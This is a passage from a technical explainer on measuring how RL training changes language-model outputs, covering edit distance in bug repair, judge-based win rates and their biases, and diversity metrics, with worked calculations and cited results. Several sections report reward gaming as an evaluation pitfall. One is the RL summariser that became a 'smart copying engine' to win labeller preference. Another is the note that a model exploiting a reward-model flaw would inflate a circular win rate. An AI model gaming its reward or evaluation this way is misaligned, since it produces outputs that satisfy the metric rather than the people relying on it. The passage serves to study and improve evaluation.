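The prompt also had a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. It therefore helps to compare the checkpoints before and after RL both with and without a request for small edits.

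### Why the smallest edit is the wrong target

Edit distance is lowest when the model changes nothing, which leaves the bug in place. Even among working repairs, a smaller edit is not always more human-like. When a bug comes from a mistaken approach, a person would replace a large part of the program. A model that instead adds one special case after another may have a low edit distance and still produce code that few people would write.

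Comparing the whole distribution of edit sizes is better than comparing only the averages. Suppose people's fixes for five bugs change 2, 2, 2, 2 and 42 tokens. The mean is 10, and a model that changes exactly 10 tokens on every bug has the same mean without matching the size of any human fix. The distributions can also match when the sizes differ on individual bugs, for instance if a model makes its large edits on the bugs that people fix with small ones. Subtracting the human edit size from the model's for each bug reveals these mismatches.

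Rewards that penalise edit size generally encourage small edits rather than human-like ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess distance for repairs that passed, and −0.2 for those that failed. The reward keeps rising as the edit shrinks, even below the size of the reference fix, and a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one. This suits bugs with a known tiny fix, and the reward worked well on them. On kinds of bug absent from training, the model passed 78.2% of tasks and had an excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when the reward depended only on correctness. On real bugs, the same reward would discourage some sound repairs that are longer than the reference.

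The choice of outputs to include can also distort the comparison. If failed repairs count, a model can score well by leaving programs unchanged. Counting only successful repairs can mislead too, because a model that improves during RL starts to solve harder bugs, which may need larger fixes. Its average edit could then grow even if it handled every old bug exactly as before. Zhu and colleagues avoided this effect when comparing versions of a model with and without reasoning by using only the tasks that both versions had solved.

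Their SFT results show why edit size should be reported with a pass rate. On new kinds of bug, the SFT model's average excess was −0.008, the lowest of any method, but it repaired only 45.8% of the programs, compared with 93.2% on the kinds it had trained on.

### Rewarding similarity to a reference patch

Some developers include the distance to a human fix in the reward, usually because running tests is difficult rather than to make the code more human-like. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results as the main reward where patches are testable, and similarity to a reference for vulnerability repairs that developers cannot check by running the code.

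*SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a model according to the similarity between its patch and the reference patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. An alternative reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise still averaged close to zero at the end of training. The model almost never reproduced a reference patch exactly, so it had little to learn from. The similarity reward led to better repairs.

A graded score is less informative when the two patches have little in common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares a reward for similar wording with a reward for similar meaning, and finds that the meaning reward produced better repairs. Setting rewards to 0 whenever similarity fell below 0.5 improved the wording reward but not the meaning reward, which suggests that low wording scores were mostly noise. This fits the `float('-inf')` example, where a correct repair shares almost none of the human fix's new tokens.

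Other rewards compare structure as well as wording. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) also rewards similarity between syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest, and between graphs of how control and data move through the program. Its syntax score is the share of the reference patch's subtrees that also appear in the model's patch. A patch that contained all of them plus a lot of unnecessary code would still get the full syntax score, so a structural score can miss over-editing unless it also counts additions.

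### When edit distance misleads

A short edit can be wrong and still have almost the same edit distance as a correct one. One program in the experiment of Damani and colleagues used `^` instead of `**` in two places and stored the result of Python's `.sort()`, which returns nothing. The SFT model corrected both operators but left the sorting mistake, an edit of 4 tokens, ignoring line breaks. VARL fixed the program with an edit of 5 tokens. The RLVR model rewrote the program and also got it wrong.

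An edit can be long without changing what the program does. Renaming a variable that appears 12 times, for example, takes 12 substitutions, or 12 deletions and 12 insertions. To check for renaming, a researcher can replace the variable names in both programs with numbered placeholders and measure the distance again. If most of the distance disappears, the model mainly changed names. It is useful to report both distances, because a reviewer still has to read the renamed lines.

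Zhu and colleagues estimated how often a large edit is mistaken for over-editing. One person examined 100 working repairs with high excess distance and found unnecessary changes in 79, while 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. A high score in their benchmark is therefore usually, but not always, a sign of over-editing.

Three experienced developers also compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When they reached a majority decision, they judged the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review 95% of the time and more faithful to the original 97% of the time. The developers were acquaintances of the researchers, and the functions were short, averaging about 10 lines. Excess distance could match developers' judgments less often for changes that span several files.

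Syntax-tree distance counts changes to a program's structure and is less sensitive to its surface form. In the training experiments of Zhu and colleagues, it ranked the methods in the same order as token distance, so the simpler token count was enough to compare them. The two distances had a rank correlation of 0.91 over 1,123 working repairs. CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two programs partly by the runs of tokens they share, sometimes ranked repairs differently. In two cases, it rated a repair that rewrote whole statements as a smaller change than one that mainly renamed variables, because the renaming broke up more of the shared runs.

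The choice of bugs limits what any of these measures can show. A competition program is usually short and self-contained, and its author only needs it to be accepted. In a large software project, other code may depend on a function, and colleagues have to review and maintain each change. People may fix bugs differently in the two settings, so matching the edit sizes in RunBugRun does not show that a model edits like a professional maintainer.

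Zhu and colleagues tested their trained models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects. For the 4-billion-parameter model, RL reduced the average edit from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, while the pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The preference for smaller edits carried over to another language and to bugs made by people. With so few successful repairs, though, the test is weak evidence of how the model would handle ordinary maintenance.

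### Editing prose

Edit distance is less informative for prose. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. Prose also has no unit tests to reject harmful edits, so a study of edited prose needs separate checks on what the edits did.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, built such checks into a reward. Their task was to make arguments from online discussions more appropriate, for example by removing personal attacks. They wanted the model to suggest separate edits that a writer could accept or reject one by one. An edit counted as human-like if it passed three tests:

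- **Meaning:** an embedding model must rate the sentences before and after the edit as similar, with a threshold that 99% of human edits meet.
- **Fluency:** a classifier must find that the edit has not made the grammar worse.
- **Edit pattern:** the sequence of kept, deleted, added and substituted words must not be too improbable under a small language model trained on such sequences from human edits. The threshold again accepts 99% of human edits.

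The full reward combined the share of edits that passed all three tests with a classifier's score for how appropriate the resulting argument was. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on 225 arguments.

| Training | Edits passing all three tests | Arguments that became appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| RL, appropriateness only | 31.6% | 89.8% |
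| RL, full reward | 66.9% | 42.2% |
| RL, full reward without the pattern test | 70.9% | 43.1% |

Rewarding only appropriateness more than doubled the share of arguments that the classifier accepted, but made the edits much less human-like by these tests. The full reward reversed the loss of human-likeness, but also nearly all of the gain in appropriateness. The pattern test seems to have contributed little. About 93% of the untrained model's edits already passed it, and removing it from the reward raised the share that passed all three tests.

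The human reference edits may also be a poor comparison. They came from Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers, where writers rarely need to tone down an insult. A person editing a hostile argument might make larger changes.

Human ratings improved much less than the automatic test results. Three native English speakers rated edits for human-likeness on a five-point scale, giving the fully trained model an average of 4.46 and the untrained one 4.42. Only the difference in fluency was statistically significant, and the raters often disagreed. Part of the rise from 54.3% to 66.9% may therefore come from the model learning to satisfy the particular classifiers in its reward.

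Ziegenbein and colleagues also fed the model's output back to it for 11 rounds. Individual edits still preserved the meaning of their sentences fairly well, and the pass rate on that test fell by only 7 percentage points. But the small changes added up, and the similarity between the whole argument and the original fell by 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical. Comparing each round only with the previous one would have missed most of this drift, so repeated edits also need to be compared with the original. When people ranked the revised arguments by overall quality, they put the 11-round version first 82% of the time, ahead of the single-round version, which had stayed closer to the original.

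## Measuring preference with win rates

A win rate is how often a judge picks a model's output over an opponent's. It measures preferences like the one for the arguments edited over 11 rounds. Win rates suit stories, essays and other open-ended text, which can't be marked right or wrong, but they depend on the judge and the opponent as well as the model.

### Running the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

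1. Pair each model output with an opponent's output for the same prompt.
2. Hide where each text came from, which includes deleting giveaways such as "Here is your story".
3. Ask the judge which text is better and in what respect, and allow ties. Then ask again with the two texts in the opposite order.
4. Count a win if the judge picks the model's text both times, a loss if it picks the opponent's both times, and otherwise a tie, worth half a win.
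5. Report the opponent, the judge, the share of ties and an interval along with the win rate.

Suppose a judge compares a model's stories with human stories on 200 prompts, and the model wins 44 times with no ties. Its win rate *p* is 44/200, or 22%. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.22 × 0.78/200), or about 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 16% to 28%.

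Judging both orders produces 400 verdicts, but *n* is still 200, because the second verdict on a pair mostly repeats the first. Using 400 would shrink the interval to 18–26% without any new stories. If the model wrote several stories per prompt, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts. Either way, the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the judge's mistakes.

The win rate also depends on how the researcher counts ties. A model with 36 wins, 16 ties and 148 losses has a win rate of 22% if each tie counts as half a win, but 19.6% (36/184) if the researcher drops ties.

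### What the opponent changes

If a judge prefers the RL model's outputs to those of the SFT model it started from, RL has improved the outputs by that judge's taste. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used RL to train a small language model to continue passages in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one. These were the same people whose choices had trained it, and the figures don't measure how either model compares with a human writer.

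A win rate against human text compares a model only with the writers who supplied that text. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by four language models, and every reader gave every model a higher average than the students. The test had only six essays per source, and professional essayists might have scored higher than the same models.

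The best way to study the effect of RL is to compare both the starting model and the RL model against the same human texts, using the same judge. If the starting model wins 35% of its comparisons with the human texts and the RL model wins 65%, both are 15 points from parity, so RL has replaced one departure from human writing with another of the same size. Comparing the two models directly would probably show only that the judge prefers the RL model.

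### Why 50% is the target, and why it is not enough

A model that matches people should win 50% of its comparisons with human text. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026), a blog post by a developer who writes as Rosmine, uses this target. Its score is twice the model's win rate against human web pages, so 1.0 means parity. GPT-5.4-mini judged 400 pairs in random order.

The best SFT version of a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.49, a win rate of about 25%. Distribution Fine Tuning, Rosmine's method for making a model's outputs match the distribution of its training text, raised the score to 0.80, a win rate of 40%. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi 2.5 and GPT 5.4 scored between 1.84 and 1.96, which are win rates of 92% to 98%. These four models had the highest win rates, but their outputs were much further from the human pages, with a maximum mean discrepancy between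 0.11 and 0.17, compared with 0.018 for Rosmine's model.

Rosmine offers training with this method as a service and has not published the algorithm, so outsiders can't check the results. The comparison of distances also favours Rosmine's model because it trained on web pages like those in the test. The win rates may favour the other models, because language-model judges tend to like text written by language models.

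A judge's bias is less of a problem when testing whether a model's texts resemble human ones than when testing whether they are better. If both sets of texts had the same distribution, even a judge that strongly prefers long sentences would pick each side half the time, because long sentences would be equally common in both. A 94% win rate from a biased judge is therefore good evidence that the model writes differently from people, though it may be poor evidence that the model writes better.

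Outputs that truly matched human writing would score 50% with every judge, so it helps to use several. When Rosmine had seven other models judge the SFT outputs, the highest score was more than three times the lowest. All seven still rated the Distribution Fine Tuning outputs higher.

A 50% win rate does not prove a match, because a model can also reach it with a mixture of excellent and dreadful stories. If half of its stories each beat 95% of human stories and the other half each beat only 5%, the win rate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50%. A researcher can detect this by comparing each of the model's stories with several human stories for the same prompt and looking at the spread of the stories' individual win rates. Comparing human stories with one another in the same way shows what spread to expect from human writing. This model's stories would cluster near 5% and 95%, while the human stories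 would probably be spread more evenly.

Even a matching spread would show similarity only in the qualities that affect the judge's choices. For instance, if the judge doesn't penalize ominous stories, a model could write only ominous stories and still score 50%.

With 200 pairs, a 50% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 57%. Narrowing the interval to 48% to 52% takes about 2,400 pairs.

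### Known biases of model judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many studies use a language model as the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the biases of five model judges with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter, about 2.8 times as long. In another, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other. With no ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge picked the longer answer 72% of the time.

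| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

These judges are no longer current, and the differences among them are large enough that anyone using a newer judge should test it directly.

People often prefer longer answers too, so a judge's preference for length should be compared with theirs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2.0 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

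**Formatting.** Two people who looked at 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. If a model puts headings in its stories and human writers don't, the headings alone could decide many comparisons. Converting both texts to plain prose before judging prevents this, but the headings are also a way the model's writing differs from human writing, so the study should report them separately.

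Soumik found almost no position bias when the two answers were identical, with scores of at most 0.04. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) reports much more of it in tournaments among four answers. As judges, Nemotron chose the first-listed answer for 67.5% of prompts and DeepSeek chose the last-listed one for 44.6%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The tournament's fixed schedule amplified the judges' biases.

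In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of creative texts in both orders and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by picking the same position both times. Kimi-K2.6 did this for 10.6% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini for 78.7%. These results may differ from Soumik's because a judge can easily call two identical answers a tie, but may choose by position when two different texts are hard to rank.

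Judging both orders stops position from favouring one side, but it can't recover the missing judgments. If 78.7% of pairs become ties, the win rate must fall between 39% and 61%, however good or bad the model is. A score near 50% from such a judge provides almost no information about the model, so the share of ties belongs in the report.

**Self-preference bias.** A judge may prefer its own outputs because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference bias as how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model of similar ability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality and found scores from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine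 favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference overall after controlling for quality.

A judge's broader preference for predictable text could matter more when the opponent is human. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that apparent self-preference is really a preference for text the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Such a judge would tend to favour a model's story over a more surprising human one, even if a different model wrote the story. Post-training appears to add little to this preference, because in the paper's own experiments it made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed what the model preferred as a judge.

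### Length-controlled win rates

Judging both orders does nothing about length bias, since the longer text is still longer when it comes second. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if the two texts were equally long. The usual method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In its simplest form:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × *d*

Here *P* is the probability that the judge picks the model's text, and *d* is the difference in length, for example the base-2 logarithm of the model text's length divided by the human text's length. The coefficient *b* measures how much length affects the judge's choice, and *a* captures everything else. Setting *d* to 0 gives the length-controlled win rate, 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)).

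Suppose the fit gives *a* = −0.4 and *b* = 1. A model story twice as long as the human one has *d* = 1, so it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or 65%. At equal length, the estimated probability is only 1/(1 + e^(0.4)), or 40%, so the model wins most of the comparisons in the first case because its stories are longer.

This method needs pairs in which the model's text is about as long as the human text, or shorter. If every model story is at least twice as long as the human story, the 40% is an extrapolation beyond the data.

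*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a related correction, a logistic regression on the judge's score and on differences in length and formatting, using pairs for which the better answer was known. On a set where the worse answer was usually longer, the correction raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58% to 86%. On a set of ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, accuracy was 94% before the correction and 93% after. The researchers fitted the regression to labels showing which answer was better, which most studies don't have. Without such labels, a regression can measure how much length affects a judge's choices, but not how much of that effect is error.

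This correction, like filtering texts by length, hides any change in length that RL caused, so a study of human-likeness should report the raw and corrected win rates along with the text lengths.

### How often judges agree with expert readers

Chen and colleagues compared eight model judges with professional evaluators of writing, using 263 pairs of creative texts, including stories, poems and scripts. The evaluators spent eight hours learning a common scoring system, then rated each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The data set includes only pairs on which at least two of three evaluators agreed, and the two texts in each pair are similar in length and free of obvious errors.

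With a plain prompt, the judges agreed with the evaluators on 51% to 64% of pairs, averaging 57.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 agreed on 53%, while Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model, had the highest agreement. Giving the judges written criteria raised the average by only about 0.2 percentage points. All the texts came from language models, so the test doesn't show how well these judges compare a model's writing with a person's.

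Better prompts can bring a model's judgments closer to people's on other tasks. On general questions to chatbots, Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58% to 69.5% by asking it to reason step by step, score each answer on five criteria and compare the answers in both orders.

A model judge can be consistent but inaccurate. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model judge gave the same verdict on creative quality in 83% of cases when the order of the texts changed, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 40% of 30 pairs. Ties were allowed, so guessing would give less than 50% agreement. Agreement was 63% on whether a text followed its instructions. Only one person reviewed each pair, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.

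Human readers also differ in their preferences. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) had a model score passages for novelty and for whether their expressions made sense in context. The novelty scores helped predict the preferences of both expert and crowdsourced readers, but the scores for making sense predicted only the crowd's. Validating a judge against crowd workers therefore doesn't show that its choices match those of experts.

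Random errors by a judge pull the win rate towards 50%, which can make a model look more human-like than it is. Suppose experts would prefer a model's story in 90% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 58% of the time, whichever story they prefer. The judge's win rate is then 0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 42%, or about 56%. A result this close to 50% would hide a very large difference, so it is important to have suitable readers check a sample of the actual pairs, including the human texts.

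### When people prefer familiar or copied text

Replacing the model judge with people swaps the model's biases for human ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that researchers in 2025 traced part of the loss of variety in post-trained models to typicality bias in human preference data, meaning that annotators favour familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also describes typicality bias as a root cause of models settling on a narrow range of safe outputs.

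A short calculation shows how a mild preference for familiar text can have this effect. Suppose this preference adds α log *p*(*y*) to the reward for an output *y*, where *p*(*y*) is the starting model's probability for that output and serves as a measure of its familiarity. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty of weight β, the probability of *y* is proportional to *p*(*y*) × e^(reward/β). For outputs of equal quality, this is proportional to *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, training squares the probabilities and rescales them, so two equally good story openings with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 end up at 0.94 and 0.06. The model's win rate would rise as its variety fell, even though no annotator had asked for less variety.

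OpenAI's 2019 work includes an early case in which training on people's preferences made a model's writing less human-like. The researchers trained the model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons in which people chose the best of four summaries. The table gives the results for news articles. The researchers checked accuracy themselves on 30 articles.

| Source of summaries | Sentences not copied from the article | Accurate summaries, out of 30 |
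|---|---|---|
| People | 96.7% | Not scored |
| Original model | 91.7% | 6 |
| SFT | 83.6% | 19 |
| RL from the original model | 2.5% | 29 |
| SFT, then RL | 69.6% | 20 |

RL turned the original model into what the researchers called a "smart copying engine". Labellers strongly preferred its summaries to the human ones, and they liked a simple program that copied the first three sentences even better. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is almost always accurate. They could also work faster by choosing whichever summary copied. The researchers disagreed with the labellers, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point.

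The model therefore achieved a high win rate against human text with summaries that almost nobody would write. Measuring the share of copied sentences revealed the problem, which would have been missed by looking at single sentences because a person had written nearly every sentence the model copied. The starting model also made a large difference, since the model that went through SFT first still wrote most of its sentences itself after RL.

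### Win rates calculated from reward scores

Some reported win rates involve no comparisons at all. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models of 70 to 410 million parameters on three data sets. For each combination, they scored the outputs of the SFT and RL versions with a reward model and calculated:

win rate = Φ(Δ / √(σ²_RL + σ²_SFT))

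Δ is the RL version's average score minus the SFT version's, each σ is the standard deviation of one version's scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the best case, Δ was 1.355 and the standard deviations were 3.48 and 4.14, which combine to √(3.48² + 4.14²) = 5.41. The ratio is 1.355/5.41, or 0.25, which gives a win rate of 59.9%.

The paper describes training one reward model per combination and uses the same symbol for it in the RL objective and in the evaluation. It appears to use the same model for both, though it doesn't say so explicitly. If so, the calculation is circular. RL adjusts the language model to raise this reward, so a win rate above 50% shows only that training raised the reward as intended. If the language model had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the win rate would rise just as much.

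This win rate still has some use as a check on training. It was below 50% for 7 of the 15 combinations, so RL often failed to raise even its own reward on new prompts. But it doesn't show what people prefer, because Haque and colleagues trained the reward model without human judgments. They used artificial pairs of an intact text and a worse one that was cut short, had its sentences shuffled or came from a different example.

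The formula can also give the wrong answer about the reward model's own preferences, because it doesn't account for which outputs share a prompt. Suppose RL raised the score by exactly 1.355 on every prompt, and the scores varied widely only because some prompts were harder than others. The RL version would win every paired comparison, but the formula could still give a win rate of about 60%. The reward model had already scored both outputs for each prompt, so counting the wins would have avoided this error, but avoiding the circularity would still require a judge that had no part in the training.

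## Measuring output diversity

Researchers measure diversity by comparing a model's outputs with one another, because a judge who reads two texts at a time cannot tell that a model writes the same story every time. The score depends on which outputs they compare and whether they compare words or meanings, and a higher score does not always mean more human-like writing.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

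Per-input diversity is how much outputs to the same prompt differ, and across-input diversity is how much outputs to different prompts differ. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They measured per-input diversity by scoring the set of outputs for each prompt and averaging the scores. To measure across-input diversity, they took one output from each prompt and scored those outputs as a single set.

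Suppose three models each write two stories about a lighthouse and two about a train. A pair of stories scores 0 if the plots are the same and 1 if they differ. Across-input diversity uses the first story for each prompt.

| Model | Lighthouse stories | Train stories | Per-input | Across-input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rescue, rescue | theft, theft | 0 | 1 |
| B | rescue, theft | rescue, theft | 1 | 0 |
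| C | rescue, rescue | rescue, rescue | 0 | 0 |

Model A has one plot per prompt, so a user who asks it for several ideas gets only one. Model B has two plots and uses both for every prompt. Its across-input score is partly bad luck, because one lighthouse story and one train story chosen at random would have different plots half of the time. Kirk and colleagues reduced the role of luck by using 500 prompts with 16 outputs each. Model C produces the same story for every prompt, an extreme case of what researchers call mode collapse.

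Human text with one response per prompt can therefore serve as a reference only for across-input diversity.

### Five ways to score a set of outputs

**Distinct-n** is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. "The dog barked" and "The dog slept" together contain six words, four of them different, so distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. They contain four two-word runs, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 3/4, or 0.75.

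Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, because common words keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this:

EAD = *U* / (*V* × (1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*T*))

*U* is the number of different n-grams, *T* is the total number and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator is the expected number of different items in *T* random draws from *V* equally likely ones. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that is about 95 for 100 words of text and 632 for 1,000 words. A set with 60 different words out of 100 has a distinct-1 score of 0.60 and a set with 400 out of 1,000 has a score of 0.40, but both have an EAD of 0.63.

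The correction depends heavily on *V*. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, as a language model's often does, the longer set's EAD is 0.40, the same as its uncorrected score. Real texts also repeat common words far more than random draws would. Researchers should therefore use the same *V* for every model and still report text lengths.

**Mean pairwise embedding distance.** This score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of outputs. The similarity is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. If three outputs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) points out that averaging any measure of similarity between two texts over all pairs and reversing the sign gives a diversity measure.

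**Diversity by natural language inference (NLI).** An NLI classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of outputs, the researcher calculates the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction in each direction, then averages the two results to get *s*. The diversity score is 1 minus the average *s* over all pairs. Two paraphrases score close to 0, two unrelated statements close to 1, and two contradictory statements, such as "The keeper drowned" and "The keeper survived", close to 2.

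NLI classifiers are trained on single sentences, so researchers have to split up longer outputs. Kirk and colleagues sampled sentences from each output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the study of Olmo 3, compares sentences in matching positions. The tenth sentence of one story is seldom logically related to the tenth sentence of another, so long stories may score near 1 even if their plots are the same.

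**Vendi Score.** This measure estimates how many different outputs a set effectively contains. For *K* outputs, the researcher puts the similarity of every pair into a *K* × *K* table, divides each entry by *K* and calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ. These are *K* numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set divides into groups of similar outputs. The score is:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

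Suppose four outputs form two identical pairs with nothing in common. Their similarities are:

```
1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

Dividing the table by 4 turns each block of ones into a block of quarters, with eigenvalues ½ and 0, so the whole table has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, so the sum in the formula gives −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and the score is exp(log 2) = 2. If three of the outputs were identical and one was different, the eigenvalues would be ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to about 1.75 because one of the two kinds is rarer.

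The Vendi Score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to *K*, the number of outputs, when they have nothing in common, so a score from 10 outputs is not comparable with one from 16. The score usually uses the same embeddings as mean pairwise distance, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

### Testing the measures against human judgement

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures on sets of responses whose diversity they had controlled. In one test, they used a language model to generate the sets at different temperatures. Measures based on n-grams rose and fell with temperature, as expected if temperature changes wording.

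In a harder test, crowd workers wrote sets of responses with varied wording. The responses in some sets also differed in meaning, while those in others did not. For a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, the answers in one set ranged from "pretty much everything" to "nothing, really", while another set had five ways to say "not much". N-gram measures were poor at distinguishing the two kinds of set. Measures based on neural networks did better, and people who rated each set's diversity did much better than any automatic measure.

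Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant's tests as evidence that EAD, embedding distance and NLI diversity all align well with human ratings. The tests don't support that claim for EAD, which is based on n-gram counts, because such counts largely failed to detect diversity of meaning. The tests also didn't include NLI diversity, which was introduced later, in 2022. Tevet and Berant used short responses, often a single sentence, so a measure that did well in their tests may not work on whole stories.

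Tevet and Berant found several problems with human ratings of diversity. People rate a set of responses as less diverse when the responses are low in quality, struggle with more than ten responses at once, and cannot reliably rate variety of form separately from variety of content. Asking people for one rating of the whole set worked better than asking how similar each pair was.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, later found a different weakness in embedding distance by comparing it with what generated programs did when run. Of three versions of Llama 3.1, the base model had the highest embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran without errors. Embedding models learn mostly from human text, so their distances may be a poor measure of diversity in a weak model's broken output.

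A small test on the task at hand can reveal such problems. For example, a researcher can use the measure to score five human stories written for one prompt and five paraphrases of a single story. If the first set does not score clearly higher, the researcher should not use the measure as evidence about plot diversity.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled its summaries at temperature 1. After RLHF, per-input diversity was much lower by both EAD and embedding distance. Across-input diversity fell much less, and NLI diversity hardly changed in either case. The model now wrote nearly the same summary of a given post each time, but its summaries of different posts still differed, as accurate summaries must.

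They chart these scores without giving exact values. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical scores for four newer models on the same task, using 10 outputs for each of 2,000 prompts. It reports similarity, which the table converts to distance.

| Model | EAD, SFT → RLHF | Embedding distance, SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.30 |
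| Gemma-7B | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.46 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.33 |

Both measures fell for every model, and embedding distance fell by a larger proportion, between 23% and 47%.

Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity in initial experiments on general instructions. They suspected their measures were at fault, because the measures suit short outputs and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Sun and colleagues found that diversity fell on a different set of instructions, where Gemma-2B's embedding distance dropped from 0.32 to 0.23.

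Annotators' preference for familiar text is one likely cause of the narrowing, but the way training uses the reward also matters. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. By EAD and embedding distance, the chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as the SFT model's, or more so. The reward model's scoring alone therefore cannot explain the drop in across-input diversity after RLHF.

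When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, the model performed worse and per-input diversity fell further, even though the penalty pulls the model toward the more varied SFT model.

Sun and colleagues instead added a reward for unfamiliar choices of words. With Llama-3.2-3B, this recovered about 55% of the variety in wording lost in RLHF, as measured by EAD, but only about 11% of the lost variety in meaning, as measured by embedding distance. The reward model's score rose slightly.

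### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

The April 2026 study of Olmo 3 tracked output diversity through each stage of training. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 outputs per prompt, usually for 500 prompts. The Think (reasoning) and Instruct models both went through SFT, then DPO on pairs of better and worse responses, then RLVR.

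The table shows changes in per-input embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL directly from the base model) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

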